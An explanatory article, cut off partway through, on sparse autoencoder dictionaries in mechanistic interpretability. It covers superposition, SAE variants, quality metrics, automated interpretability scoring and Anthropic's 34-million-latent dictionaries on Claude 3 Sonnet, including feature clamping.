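# Large sparse dictionaries trained on production language models, 2024 to 2026

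## What a sparse dictionary is and how its quality is measured

A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions learned from the internal activity of a language model. Adding up a few of these directions, each in the right amount, approximates the model's internal state at a given moment. Sparse dictionaries are used in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by working out what their parts compute. They are appealing because a single direction, or entry, often matches something a person can name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba's Qwen team, Fudan University and others trained dictionaries on full-size language models. The largest dictionary had 34 million entries. The basic method was developed slightly earlier, on far smaller models.

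### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. Its weights are the numbers that training has fixed. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights for one particular text. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every token has a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that passes through all the layers in turn. Each layer has two blocks: an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each token by itself. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write a layer as two additions:

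x_mid = x + attention(x, earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Both blocks add to the vector, so at any depth it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier blocks have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It has the same number of entries at every layer.

Reading activations one neuron at a time, where a neuron is one unit of the MLP's hidden layer, mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity*, from Anthropic (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The residual stream is no easier to read, because nothing ties a concept to any one of its coordinates. Applying an invertible linear transformation to the whole stream, and undoing it in the weights that read from the stream,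 would change the coordinates entirely but leave the model's behavior identical.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offered a two-part explanation. The first part is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a feature, a property such as "this text is in French", as a direction in its activation space, and that the feature's strength is how far the activation vector extends along that direction. The second is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than their vectors have dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network that uses these can represent many more features, but the features interfere, since one active feature looks like a slight activation of many others.

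In their simplest demonstration, a tiny network was trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active with value 1, it causes a false reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each neighbour and a negative one on the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes all four false readings, but also shrinks the true value from 1 to 0.69. This method breaks down when several features are active together, which seldom happens when features are rare.

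Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" whether this carries over to real language models. They also had trouble defining a feature, and settled loosely on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, a definition they conceded is slightly circular. Later theory has studied how well a decoder can recover overlapping features. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, a single linear map that must recover every combination of active features needs a layer whose number of dimensions grows nearly as the square of the number of active features. Dictionary quality is hard to measure mostly because real models come with no list of their true features to check a dictionary against.

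### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions from a large unknown set, finding that set is a known mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning. Working out exactly which directions make up a given vector is computationally intractable in general, so Bricken and colleagues used an approximation, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a two-layer network that encodes a vector as a sparse set of coefficients, one per direction, and tries to reconstruct the vector from them. They chose it partly because it takes less computation and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access. An SAE is built much like one of the model's own MLP blocks, so it should have similar capabilities.

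In equations, with x for the activation vector:

z = σ(E x + b)

x̂ = D z + c

E is the encoder matrix, D the decoder matrix, and b and c are learned constants. Every entry of the dictionary, or latent, owns one row of E and one column of D. The encoder takes the dot product of x with the latent's row and adds a constant, which gives the latent's pre-activation. The activation rule σ then sets most pre-activations to zero. What survives is z, the list of latent activations, and the decoder multiplies each active latent's direction (its column of D) by its activation and adds up the results to get x̂, the reconstruction. Training adjusts all of these numbers over millions or billions of activation vectors to minimise

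L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, S(z) is a penalty on using many latents, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. There are no labels anywhere in the process: people look for the meaning of a latent only after training has finished.

The original rule for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. It is used with an L1 penalty, the sum of the activations. The aim is to limit the *number* of active latents, but that count has no useful gradient for training, so the sum is used instead. Suppose three latents have activations 2.0, 0.3 and 0.1. Switching off the third lowers the L1 penalty by 0.1λ, but so does reducing the first from 2.0 to 1.9, which leaves the number of active latents unchanged and makes the reconstruction worse. L1 training therefore shrinks all activations. The penalty can also be lowered without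 changing the reconstruction, by making the encoder's outputs smaller and the decoder's directions longer. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing every decoder direction at length one; Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) adopted at OpenAI in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the k largest pre-activations and zeroes the rest. It needs no penalty, because k fixes the sparsity directly. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, passes a pre-activation through unchanged if it is above the threshold, and returns zero otherwise. Applied to four latents with pre-activations 2.0, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.5, the rules differ as follows:

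| Rule | Activations | Active latents |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.0, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 3 |
| TopK with k = 1 | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| JumpReLU with threshold 0.2 | 2.0, 0.3, 0, 0 | 2 |

Suppose the 0.1 is noise from interference. A ReLU dictionary can remove it by lowering the constant b by 0.2, but the remaining activations then become 1.8 and 0.1, which understates the real signal. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Jumping Ahead* for JumpReLU, which separates the decision about whether a latent is active from the estimate of how active it is. The threshold is hard to train because a tiny change in it has no effect on most inputs. It does affect the average over many inputs, because some pre-activations lie close to the threshold, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope from those borderline cases alone. The threshold rises when the borderline activations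 reduce reconstruction error by less than λ, the penalty for an active latent, and falls when they reduce it by more. On Google's Gemma 2 9B model, their dictionaries reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK ones at the same sparsity. TopK uses k latents on every token, however simple or complicated, while JumpReLU lets the number vary.

A transcoder has the same two-layer form, but it takes the input of a layer's MLP and learns to reproduce the MLP's output as a sparse sum of directions. Dunefsky and colleagues use transcoders to trace computation through the MLP, because one latent's direct contribution to a later one is its activation times a fixed number that depends only on the weights.

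### Size, sparsity and fidelity

Reports on dictionaries quote the same handful of numbers:

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Number of latents | 4,096 rows in the encoder: width 4,096 |
| Expansion factor | Width divided by the length of the activation vector | 4,096 latents for 512 numbers: 8× |
| L0 | Average number of latents active on a token | 40, 60 and 80 active on three tokens: L0 of 60 |
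| Variance explained | One minus the squared error, as a share of the error from always guessing the average activation | Error of 35 against 100: 65% |
| Dead latents | Latents that never activate over a long sample, usually 10 million tokens | 168 silent out of 4,096: 4.1% dead |
| Substituted loss | The model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation | Loss rises from 2.0 to 2.2: a cost of 0.2 |

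Substituted loss deserves the most attention, because a reconstruction can be numerically close and still miss the small part of the activation that the model uses. Many papers convert it into "loss recovered", a percentage scale on which the intact model scores 100 and the model with the activation replaced by zeros scores 0. If the loss is 2.0 for the intact model, 2.2 under substitution and 12 after zeroing, the dictionary recovers 98%. If zeroing had raised the loss only to 3, the same dictionary would recover 80%. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a dictionary that explains the model's behaviour very poorly can score high, as Gao and colleagues point out.

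Sparsity trades off against fidelity at a given width, so researchers compare dictionaries by plotting one against the other. A better curve does not mean more understandable latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each possible vector its own entry, but its latents would explain nothing. Sparsity can also make latents harder to interpret in dictionaries of finite width. A dictionary with one latent for "mammal" and one for "pig" has to use both on the word "pig", unless the first latent comes to mean "mammal, except pigs". Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe this defect, feature absorption, in *SAEBench*, and give the example of a latent for words starting with S that activates on 95% of them and skips the rest for no apparent reason. They scored more than 200 SAEs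 on eight measures. The Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one, did slightly worse on sparsity and fidelity but substantially better at keeping separate concepts in separate latents.

### Automated interpretability

Having a person read the passages that activate a latent is the most direct test of whether it means something, but nobody can do that for a million latents. Automated interpretability uses a language model instead. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure for neurons. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations, wrote a short description of the neuron, and then predicted from that description alone how active the neuron would be on each token of other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. OpenAI released descriptions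 of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 scored 0.8 or higher, and the vast majority scored poorly.

The same procedure applies to latents unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports results for the first five latents in one of its dictionaries, an arbitrary sample rather than a selection of the best. The description "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, one about legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than a description with no predictive value.

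Predicting an activation for every token is expensive, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced it with yes-or-no questions. In "detection", the scoring model reads a passage and the description and judges whether the latent is active anywhere in the passage. In "fuzzing", some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether the marks are in the right places. Their pipeline shows the describing model 40 passages of 32 tokens each, for about $200 per million latents. Showing only the strongest activations tends to produce a specific description that fits those cases but misses weaker ones, while sampling evenly across all strengths can make the description too vague to be useful.

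High scores have misled researchers in at least two ways. One is by rewarding descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a neuron, studied by Bills and colleagues, that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well because the scoring did little to penalize descriptions that also covered text where the neuron was inactive. This problem is worst for narrow latents, and larger dictionaries have more of them.

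The other, deeper problem is that latents can score well even when the underlying model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on models whose weights they had replaced with random noise of matching mean and variance. In many settings, the latents got fuzzing scores close to those from the trained model, and the gap narrowed as the models grew from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Latents from the random models mostly activated on one or a few specific tokens at every depth, whereas latents from the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Fuzzing scores don't reflect this difference because they measure how well a latent can be described, and "activates on the word *file*" is an excellent description. Text itself has a lot of sparse structure,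 and a random network may pass it along.

The scores are also noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran one automated interpretability test five times on the same dictionary. The scores averaged about 0.84, and two single scores had to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful. The test can therefore separate very different dictionaries, but among four close variants of one design, noise from the random seed and from when the measurement was taken obscured the difference between variants. Chanin also tested some other measures on artificial data with known true features. Two of them, which score how cleanly removing a few latents removes one concept, failed several checks and at some settings got worse as training went on. Automated interpretability cannot be tested this way, because artificial features have no meaning for a language model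 to describe.

### What small models had shown by late 2023

Much of the early evidence for dictionaries came from sources other than scores. Cunningham and colleagues studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and found dictionary latents easier to describe than neurons, random directions or the output of standard statistical decompositions. This advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the final one.

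Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion MLP activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activated one latent and 98% of those that activated it strongly. No neuron behaved similarly, and the closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When they repeated the process on a second transformer with a different random initialization, they found a latent whose activations correlated with the Arabic latent's at 0.91. The researchers also held latents at high values while the model generated text, and the text changed to fit their interpretation of each latent. This last result is especially strong evidence because the SAE is trained only on activations, not on the model's output, so the training could not have built in a sensible effect on the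 output.

To judge the typical latent, Bricken and colleagues had one team member score latents and neurons without knowing which was which. Those scoring above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the annotator could not even form a guess. The 4,096-latent dictionary recovered 79% of the loss, and the widest recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned against reading too much into these percentages, since each further gain may need many more latents than the last. They also saw feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary reappears as several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. This left them unsure whether a correct number of latents exists.

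The remaining problem was size. For one MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, an SAE with an expansion factor of 100 would have about 20 billion parameters. Finding rare features might also require training it on a large share of the original model's training text, and Bricken and colleagues thought this could cost more than training the original model. Anthropic was still optimistic, and its summary of the work for general readers, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, described the next main obstacle as "engineering rather than science". Nobody had yet shown that the method worked on a model that people used. Templeton and colleagues, who took up the problem at Anthropic, thought the engineering might prove impractical, or large models might work differently enough that the method would not carry over.

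## Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024: three dictionaries of up to 34 million latents

Templeton and colleagues published their results on 21 May 2024 and posted the paper to arXiv two years later. They trained three SAEs on the production version of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time, which Anthropic had fine-tuned as a chat assistant. They reported that the method also worked on the model before fine-tuning.

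Sonnet is proprietary, so *Scaling Monosemanticity* omits its size and the units on some plots. Outsiders can therefore only guess at the expansion factors, the number of latents per residual-stream dimension. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that these would be 83, 333 and 2,833 if Sonnet's residual stream had about 12,000 dimensions, like GPT-3's. The post's author suspected a smaller model with about 8,200 dimensions, which would make the factors higher. The author's own team had mostly used a factor of 2.

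### Layer, data and training recipe

All three dictionaries decompose the residual stream halfway through the model. One reason for using the residual stream is that it has fewer dimensions than the MLP's hidden layer, so an SAE trained on it has fewer weights and takes less computation to train and run.

Another reason for using the residual stream was what Templeton and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. A model may compute part of a feature in one layer and the rest in the next, so an SAE trained on one MLP would capture only one part. The residual stream combines the parts from all earlier layers. The researchers chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract features there.

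The dictionaries were trained on Sonnet's activations on text that resembled parts of its pretraining data. The text contained no images and none of the "Human:" and "Assistant:" dialogue on which Anthropic fine-tunes its models. Templeton and colleagues considered this a superficial limitation of early work and hoped to use more representative data later, but a feature that Sonnet uses only when talking to users would have had little chance of getting a latent.

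The recipe itself comes from the April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes. Before training, the researchers multiply all activations by one constant, so that the average squared length of the vector equals its number of dimensions. The aim is for a given L1 coefficient, the λ in the loss, to mean the same thing on models of different sizes. λ starts at zero and rises to its final value over the first 5% of training. The default final value is 5, and Templeton and colleagues used it on Sonnet. The April notes show what the choice does to a dictionary of 131,072 latents on the residual stream of a four-layer model:

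| λ | L0 | Normalized squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 9.5% | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33 | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 9 | 25.5% | 83.9% |

Anthropic chose a coefficient of 5 by looking at which dictionaries were most useful for later analysis. The numbers in the table don't show that 5 is the right value, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that another value, or a different objective, might work better.

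### Dividing compute between width and training steps

The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to its width times the number of training steps. With a fixed amount of compute, doubling the width therefore halves the number of steps. The researchers trained on each piece of text only once, so the number of steps also determines how much text the SAE is trained on.

Templeton and colleagues borrowed a method from language model training to decide how to divide compute between dictionary width and training steps. They trained many smaller SAEs with different widths and numbers of steps, and recorded the lowest loss for each compute budget. The lowest loss fell roughly as a power law, meaning that each doubling of compute cut it by about the same proportion. The best width and number of steps also grew as power laws, with width growing somewhat faster. They used this analysis to set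 the number of steps for the 34-million-latent dictionary. The best learning rate fell as budgets grew, so they extrapolated that trend to choose rates to try on the large runs.

There are two reasons for caution about such an extrapolation. The loss is only a proxy for what people want from a dictionary, and the April notes warned that low loss might stop indicating useful latents at sufficient scale. The trend may also be specific to the layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 open dictionaries covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models, and found that the benefit of extra width differs from layer to layer. It depends partly on intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways the activations can vary around a typical point. In their experiments on artificial data, intrinsic dimension governed how fast reconstruction improved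 with width.

Earlier studies found that intrinsic dimension tends to peak in the middle layers. Anthropic may therefore have chosen a layer where adding latents improves accuracy relatively little, although only Anthropic could check this on Sonnet.

### Sparsity, fidelity and dead latents

For each of the three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. With 34 million latents to choose from, 300 is less than a thousandth of one percent. The dictionaries differed most in how many of their latents were dead:

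| Width | Dead latents | Live latents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary is 32 times as wide as the smallest but has only about 11 times as many live latents. Anthropic's 2023 setup often produced many dead latents at large widths. The improved recipe in the April notes had seemed to fix this, with under 1% dead at the end of training and widths in the single-digit millions working "without issues". Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the share of dead latents, and OpenAI published remedies within weeks as part of its work on GPT-4.

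Some of the latents counted as dead in the largest dictionary may only be rare. The usual test counts a latent as dead if it doesn't activate in a sample of 10 million tokens, but a latent that activates on one token in 12 million has about a 43% chance of not activating in a sample that size.

Some readers thought 300 active latents was a lot. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, compared this with a rule of thumb of 20 to 100 for most models. In a reply to the post, the researcher Joseph Bloom suggested that the true number of active features might be very high. Later work by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, summarised in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, gives this some support. They found that an SAE mixes correlated features together if it is allowed too few active latents, and produces degenerate mixtures if it is allowed too many. They concluded that many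 commonly used dictionaries allow too few.

The 65% is harder to excuse because the dictionaries leave up to 35% of the variance in Sonnet's middle-layer activations unexplained. Alongside these figures, Templeton and colleagues did not report the model's loss when the reconstructions replace the original activations, which would have shown how much the model uses the missing part.

### Tests of interpretability

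Templeton and colleagues began with four latents whose meaning seemed obvious. One in the largest dictionary activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another on discussions of brain science. One in the smallest activates on tourist attractions and another on transit infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes.

For each latent, they took about 1,000 tokens on which it was active and had Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time, score how well the latent's description matched the text:

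| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The description has nothing to do with the passage |
| 1 | It fits the passage vaguely, or fits a part far from the marked token |
| 2 | It fits the marked token loosely, or fits the text close by |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the marked text |

The strongest activations matched the latents' descriptions very well, but weaker activations matched them less well. At low strength, the Golden Gate Bridge latent activated on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit latent activated on instructions about which through-holes to use for a mechanical part. Templeton and colleagues offered several explanations without deciding between them. For example, Sonnet might use weak activations to represent low confidence or a related idea, or interference from other features might add noise. They worried little about the weak activations because the strongest ones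 have the most effect on the model's behaviour.

The latents generalise beyond the text they were trained on. The Golden Gate Bridge latent activates on pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary's training data had no images. The researchers also gave the model the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. In every language, this latent had the highest average activation in the dictionary.

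The researchers tested a more abstract latent by varying the input. It activated on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it was not simply detecting typos. It also activated on division by zero, invalid function arguments and programs that exit with an error code. The researchers concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code, and suspected that other latents represent further kinds. Another latent activates on the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. The researchers also clamped latents, fixing their values while the model ran, and found that many such latents affect what Sonnet writes.

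These examples are all hand-picked. To assess typical latents, Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents with 100 random MLP neurons. Following the procedure of Bills and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus wrote descriptions and predicted activations on new text. The latents scored significantly higher on average. Random latents also did better than neurons from the preceding layer on the 0 to 3 rubric. When the researchers read through samples of 50 latents and 50 neurons, they found that the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts.

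"Scaling Monosemanticity" also tests whether the SAE merely rediscovered neurons. Every earlier MLP writes into the residual stream, so a latent there might just track one neuron from an earlier layer. The test computed the correlation between each of a random subset of latents in the smallest dictionary and every neuron in all preceding layers. For 82% of these latents, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, and the best-matching neurons had almost no resemblance in meaning to their latents.

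These tests show that the latents are easier to describe than neurons and are not copies of them. But neurons are an easy comparison, because most were already known to be polysemantic. Heap and colleagues later found that latents from models with random weights can also score well on automated tests, and Templeton and colleagues did not test for this. The latents' generalisation across languages, images and programming languages is better evidence that Sonnet itself has learned something, because surface patterns in the text are unlikely to produce it.

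### How much of a concept one latent covers

The rubric measures specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the latent is active. It doesn't measure sensitivity, which is whether the latent is active when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring sensitivity because they needed an unbiased sample of text about each concept.

Two months later, the July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported a way round the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 passages of 128 tokens and rated, from 0 to 10, how relevant each of the four showcased concepts was to each passage. The researchers then checked whether the matching latent activated anywhere in each passage rated 9 or 10. Too few passages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge to assess that latent, but the other three did not activate on most of the relevant passages. For example, the brain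 science latent did not activate on a passage, rated 10, about molecules that stop nerve fibres from regrowing, and the tourist attraction latent did not activate on a description of Angkor Wat.

Other latents covered some of these gaps. One activates near the word "brain" in contexts where the brain science latent often does not. Even so, the researchers could not account for every clear instance of a concept with any combination of interpretable latents. The short labels in the original paper therefore seem too broad. "Brain sciences" is a fair description of the text that activates the latent, but the latent does not detect brain science in general.

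### Feature splitting

Part of the explanation is that a larger dictionary divides a topic more finely. Templeton and colleagues compared latents by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, were close to the latent for the bridge. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still.

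They then followed one topic across all three dictionaries. The smallest dictionary's single San Francisco latent splits into two in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million dictionary, all with nearby directions and narrower meanings. Bricken and colleagues had seen this feature splitting in a one-layer model. The two larger dictionaries also have a group of latents about earthquakes near the San Francisco ones, but the researchers found nothing related in the same neighbourhood of the smallest.

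It is hard to tell whether splitting brings the dictionary closer to the concepts that Sonnet uses. The eleven latents might match eleven things that the model represents separately, or they might be a side effect of the sparsity penalty. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) illustrates the second possibility with coloured shapes. One latent for "red triangle" incurs a smaller penalty than separate latents for "red" and "triangle", because only one latent has to be active, so training favours the combination even if the model represents colour and shape separately. The problem gets worse with width because larger dictionaries have more room for such combinations.

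*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that larger dictionaries contained both entirely new latents and finer versions of latents from smaller dictionaries. But some latents in the larger dictionaries derived from several latents in a smaller one, which looks more like combining than splitting.

An experiment showing that the split latents have separate effects on the model would settle the matter. For a reported case of splitting in GPT-2 small, the literature survey in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* found no such experiment.

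### Which concepts get their own latent

To see how completely the dictionaries cover a subject, Templeton and colleagues checked for individual concepts in three steps:

1. They gave Sonnet a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five latents most active on its last token.
2. Sonnet wrote a description of each of these latents from the text that activates it.
3. A person judged whether any description singled out the concept, or part of it, as the main thing the latent responds to.

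The rule in the last step was fairly strict. "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not count, while "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" barely counted.

Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the 34-million-latent dictionary. The reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own, because several broader latents can identify it together. Their example is New York City, which could be identified by a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state.

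How often a concept appears in text best predicted whether it had its own latent. The researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), choosing words with few other meanings, and counted how often each word appeared in a stand-in for the SAE's training data. Elements mentioned often almost always had a latent, and those mentioned rarely did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency cut-off was similar in all four categories.

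The cut-off, the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent, was consistently slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. That quotient was about one in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary, one in 2.7 million for the middle one and one in 12 million for the largest. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided.

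By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents before it is likely to contain one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, some 85 times as many as the largest dictionary has. The amount of training text probably has to grow too, and it must grow in proportion to the number of latents if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, as Templeton and colleagues suppose. Since compute depends on width times steps, 85 times the width and 85 times the steps would take roughly 7,000 times as much compute. The usual test for dead latents would also have to change, because a working latent for this concept would not fire at all in 99% of 10-million-token samples.

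Training an SAE on narrower text might capture rare concepts with less compute, because a rare chemical element appears much more often in chemistry papers. This works only if what matters is a concept's frequency in the SAE's training data, rather than in Sonnet's pretraining data. Templeton and colleagues could not tell which frequency matters, because they trained the SAEs on a mixture very similar to Sonnet's pretraining data.

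Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain why frequency should matter so much. They treat training as a problem of sharing out N latents among the model's features:

total loss = Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with n₁ + n₂ + … = N

Here pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents devoted to it, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains on it with that many latents. Suppose every feature is either present or absent. With no latent, the loss on a feature is 1. One latent reconstructs it perfectly, leaving only the sparsity penalty λ (below 1 in this simplified model), and further latents don't help. Giving feature i a latent therefore reduces the total loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), so N latents are best used on the N most common features. If frequencies follow Zipf's law, by which the nth most common item is about 1/n as common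 as the first, then doubling N halves the frequency of the rarest feature covered. This matches the pattern in Sonnet, and Templeton and colleagues had suspected a link to Zipf's law.

Continuous features can take up many of a dictionary's latents. An SAE trained on points around a circle can keep lowering its loss by covering the circle with more latents, each active on a shorter arc. In a simulation where only the most common feature was continuous in this way, 100 million latents covered just 3 million features, because most of the latents went to that one feature.

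Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether real dictionaries have this problem. When they also varied the intensity of the points on their artificial shapes, which they think is more realistic, the SAEs stopped adding latents at about two per dimension and the problem disappeared. The Sonnet results are mildly reassuring too. If most of the extra latents had gone to a few continuous features, the cut-off frequency should have fallen more slowly than the number of live latents grew, but over the range that Anthropic tested, it fell at about the same rate.

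### The limits Anthropic stated

Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had not found "anywhere near 'all the features'" in Sonnet, even in the one layer they studied. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training Sonnet had.

In the July notes, Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, roughly estimated how many features the largest dictionary misses. It has latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Sonnet also has knowledge of small coffee shops and street intersections there. Each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, so Sonnet should have at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary has latents. Olah compared the rare features to dark matter because researchers can see their influence on the model's knowledge but cannot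 observe them directly.

More compute would not solve the lack of a ground truth. The researchers want interpretability, but nobody knows what mixture of reconstruction error and sparsity serves it best. For example, they believed their dictionaries were significantly harmed by shrinkage, the L1 penalty's tendency to make activations too small. When they tried to fix it with a penalty based on the tanh function, the standard measures improved but the latents became less interpretable, and they didn't know why. Anthropic later changed its method, and in January 2025 Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues published a recipe with a learned threshold for each latent, drawing on Rajamanoharan and colleagues.

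Training on the residual stream also only partly solves cross-layer superposition. The residual stream contains what earlier layers have contributed to a feature, but if later layers add the rest, a dictionary trained in the middle of the model captures an incomplete version. Templeton and colleagues considered this a very fundamental issue and did not know how to solve it.

Anthropic's researchers concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms to reduce the compute required. One idea was to split the SAE into parts and run only some of them on each token. Another was to train it on how activations affect the model's output as well as on the activations themselves, which might let it learn rare features from less data. Anthropic had briefly tried a version of the second idea on a one-layer transformer, and at first glance the latents looked about as good as those from a standard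 SAE.

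## Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024: steering, safety-related features and the reception

The text that activates a latent shows what the latent responds to, but not whether Sonnet uses it. To test this, Templeton and colleagues changed the values of latents while Sonnet was running and compared the output with its normal output.

### How clamping works

The dictionary splits Sonnet's middle-layer activation, x, into a reconstruction and a leftover error. To clamp a latent, the researchers replaced its activation in the reconstruction with a fixed value, put the unchanged error back, and ran the later layers on the result. They did this at every token. All the other latents keep their values, so the new activation is simply

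x′ = x + (c − fᵢ) dᵢ

where fᵢ is the activation that latent i would have had, c is the value it is clamped to, and dᵢ is its direction. On most of the test prompts the latent would have been inactive, so clamping adds the same vector to every token. Because the error goes back in, steering can work well even with a dictionary that reconstructs poorly.

The researchers expressed c as a multiple of the latent's highest activation on the SAE's training data. They usually had to set c outside the observed range to get interesting effects, possibly because related latents are normally active together and clamping changes only one. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum, and the strength needed varied between latents. At around 100 times the maximum, Sonnet typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated forever. Negative values subtract the latent's direction, although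 the encoder never produces negative activations itself.

### The bridge, the bug and the forgotten word

When asked about its physical form, Sonnet normally answers that it is an AI model and has none. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge latent to 10 times its maximum activation made it answer "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Clamping the transit infrastructure latent to 5 times its maximum made Sonnet mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have.

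Templeton and colleagues found the steering results compelling because they had named each latent from text that activates it, then tested the name on prompts that do not activate it. The test is still loose, because a direction that only made words about bridges more likely would pass it too. Clamping a latent to 10 times its maximum activation also puts Sonnet in a state that ordinary text does not produce.

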